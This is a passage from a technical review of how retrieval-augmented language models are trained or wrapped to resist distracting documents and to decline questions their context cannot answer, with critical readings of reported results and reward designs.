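Even the corrected gain depends on which baseline is right. In the main benchmark, untrained Qwen3 4B averaged 45.2 with random documents and 32.7 with distractors, about the same as after RARE training. In the training comparison, the untrained model scored much lower, at 35.7 and 24.6. On competition mathematics with random documents, it scored 60.0 in the main benchmark and 18.7 in the training comparison. Different settings might explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't establish that RARE training improved on the usual version of the model.

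*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) develops a similar reward without a second model to judge the quotation. The reward rises when the reasoning overlaps with the key evidence and falls when it overlaps with distractors. Phrases that appear in both the evidence and the distractors don't count. The penalty is meant to stop a model from earning the reward by copying everything in the prompt.

### Training selected neurons and layers

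Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, first looked for neurons, the single units within a layer, that respond to relevant or irrelevant text. They gave Llama 3 8B a question alone, then with a relevant or irrelevant document. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activity by its estimated effect on the output, and selected 100 neurons for relevant text, 100 for irrelevant text and 30 for both.

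Training then had two stages. The first taught the model to end its output without an answer when the documents were irrelevant, and changed only the 100 neurons that respond to irrelevant text. The second taught it to summarize the useful part of mixed documents, and changed all 230 neurons as well as the three layers with the most neurons responding to irrelevant text. Unlike masking attention heads, this method changes the model's weights.

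Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 60.1% without training to 66.3%. PA-RAG, the best competing training method, reached 64.2%. The model that Yoran and colleagues trained in 2023 scored 56.1%, lower than a Llama 2 13B chat model without robustness training (59.9%), so its robustness didn't carry over well to this test.

On three of the sets, Lee and colleagues also separated prompts that contained the answer from those that didn't. Average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.7% with the answer present and from 17.7% to 21.5% without it. They interpret the second increase as a sign of less hallucination. But declining doesn't count as correct, so a model that had only learned to decline would score lower on those prompts. The additional correct answers probably came from memory, inference or guesses.

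The first stage alone lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 62.1% to 61.2%, which the researchers attribute to the model suppressing useful evidence as well as noise. Both stages together raised it to 68.5%. Updating only the three layers in the second stage, and not the individual neurons, gave 68.2%, while choosing the layers from random neurons gave only 63.7%. The neuron search therefore helped mainly by showing which layers to train.

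### Deciding whether to release an answer

Selective generation, as Joren and colleagues use it, leaves the answering model unchanged and uses a separate program to decide whether to show its answer. Because models often answer correctly from insufficient context, the program considers the model's confidence as well as the context:

1. The answering model writes an answer and estimates its chance of being correct. For an open model, the researchers instead sample 20 answers and have the model judge their correctness several times.
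2. A smaller rater, FLAMe 24B, splits the retrieved text into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if it judges any piece sufficient.
3. A logistic regression combines the confidence and the label into a predicted chance of hallucination.
4. The system answers if this prediction is below a chosen threshold and declines otherwise.

The rater's labels matched human labels on 87.8% of the 115 difficult cases. Splitting the text could cause errors when an answer depends on facts in different pieces, because no single piece would be sufficient.

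For a simple version of the calculation, let *c* be the confidence and let *s* be 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. With made-up weights, the regression might be:

Chance of hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 2 − 4*c* − *s*

| Confidence | Context | Predicted chance of hallucination | Decision with a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Sufficient | 14% | Answer |
| 70% | Insufficient | 31% | Decline |
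| 90% | Insufficient | 17% | Answer |

A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage but usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. Joren and colleagues report that adding the context label improved correctness among answered questions by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA exceeded 5% near 70% coverage. The label gave no benefit for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, where the model's overall accuracy was only 18.4%.

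These gains are measured against confidence alone at the same coverage, so they don't show how many correct answers are lost by declining. Suppose a model would answer 570 of 1,000 questions correctly and 430 incorrectly. At 70% coverage, confidence alone might leave 455 correct and 245 incorrect answers, and adding the label might change this to 490 and 210. The combined method then gives 220 fewer wrong answers than the original model, but it also withholds 80 correct ones.

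### Why training on "I don't know" backfired

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral 7B itself to abstain, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples from either MuSiQue or HotpotQA. One version of the training data kept all the correct answers. The others replaced 20% of them with "I don't know", either at random or only where the context was insufficient. The next table separates the three outcomes.

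| Training | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: abstained | MuSiQue: hallucinated | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

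The paper's introduction describes a higher abstention rate but fewer correct answers. This is true only compared with the version trained on correct answers alone. Both "I don't know" versions abstained less and hallucinated more than the untrained model.

After training, the share of correct answers on MuSiQue fell by 5.8 points, but the trained versions abstained on at most 2.2% of questions. Most of the lost correct answers must therefore have been replaced by wrong answers rather than abstentions.

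The training data was inconsistent about when to decline. Only 44% of the HotpotQA examples had sufficient context, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 didn't. Even when all 400 replacements came from that group, roughly 720 examples still trained the model to answer without enough information. With random replacement, about 176 examples trained it to decline when the text was sufficient. Replacing answers also left fewer examples of correct answers.

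The way the researchers chose the final model may have worsened the results. Training was unstable, and they kept the saved version that gave the most correct answers, which could favor versions that rarely abstained. They didn't isolate the cause of the losses, and results from one small model are weak evidence that abstention training can't work.

R-tuning instead chooses examples by finding questions that the model gets wrong and using a refusal as the target for each. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts this method to retrieval. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on flawed contexts and concluded that selective refusal is trainable. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't improve it, and refusal accuracy fell below 50% on tasks with several documents.

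### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *w* and declining earns *a*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than the reward for declining when:

*p* > (*a* + *w*) / (1 + *w*)

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so guessing is better than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right. *TruthRL* (2025) instead subtracts 1 for a wrong answer and gives 0 for declining, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for declining separately for each question. It starts this reward at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, which also puts the threshold at 50%,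 then adjusts it if the model declines too often or too rarely.

A fixed penalty can make a model decline every question. *KARL* (2026) found that models sometimes began abstaining heavily early in training. Once all the sampled replies to a question are refusals, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards an expression of uncertainty as much as a correct answer, so answering never earns more than declining. The paper argues that models still answer when confident because that preserves more of their original behavior. After this training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance,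 especially in larger models.

These rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, not on whether the retrieved text supports it, so a correct answer from memory gets the same reward as one from the evidence. A RAG system that must stay within its documents would need a reward that also depends on whether the documents support the answer.
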